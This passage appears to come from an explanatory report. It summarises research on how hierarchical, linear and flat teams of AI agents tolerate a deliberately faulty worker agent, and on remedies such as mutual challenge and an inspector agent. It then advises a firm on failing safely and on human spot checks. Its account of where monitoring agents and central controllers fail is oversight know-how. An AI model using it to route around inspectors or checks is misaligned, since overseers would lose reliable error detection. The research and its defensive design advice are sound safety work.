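Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the hierarchical systems to the higher agent seeing several answers to the same problem, which lets it reject a bad one. In a linear system, the next agent sees only the faulty answer. This suggests that duplicated work protects a team at least as much as having an agent in charge does, since an orchestrator that gives each agent a different task has no answers to compare.

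The ranking is based on only two systems per structure, and these differ in more than structure. One linear system and one flat system handled only programming, where a faulty agent did the most damage (a drop of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation). This may have made those structures look weaker. Inserted errors improved some results, particularly in a hierarchical system built around debate.

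The faulty agent was also always a worker, such as a programmer or debater, and never the judge or the agent that gave the final answer. The experiment therefore did not test teams with a faulty orchestrator, and a hierarchical team might do worst in that case.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. They told every agent to challenge messages that looked wrong, and they added an inspector to review and correct messages. In two of the more vulnerable systems, the two together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, an inspector that reads every message is another central component that can fail.

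The firm can keep one shared kernel for the twenty teams and limit the damage from its mistakes. If the kernel stops working, the register should accept no filings until the kernel is working again, so that a failure causes delays instead of unapproved entries. A person can also compare a random sample of filings with the original documents, without using the kernel's records. The firm should try new rules on two teams first. A short trial can miss rare mistakes, so the firm also needs a quick way to restore the old rule everywhere.
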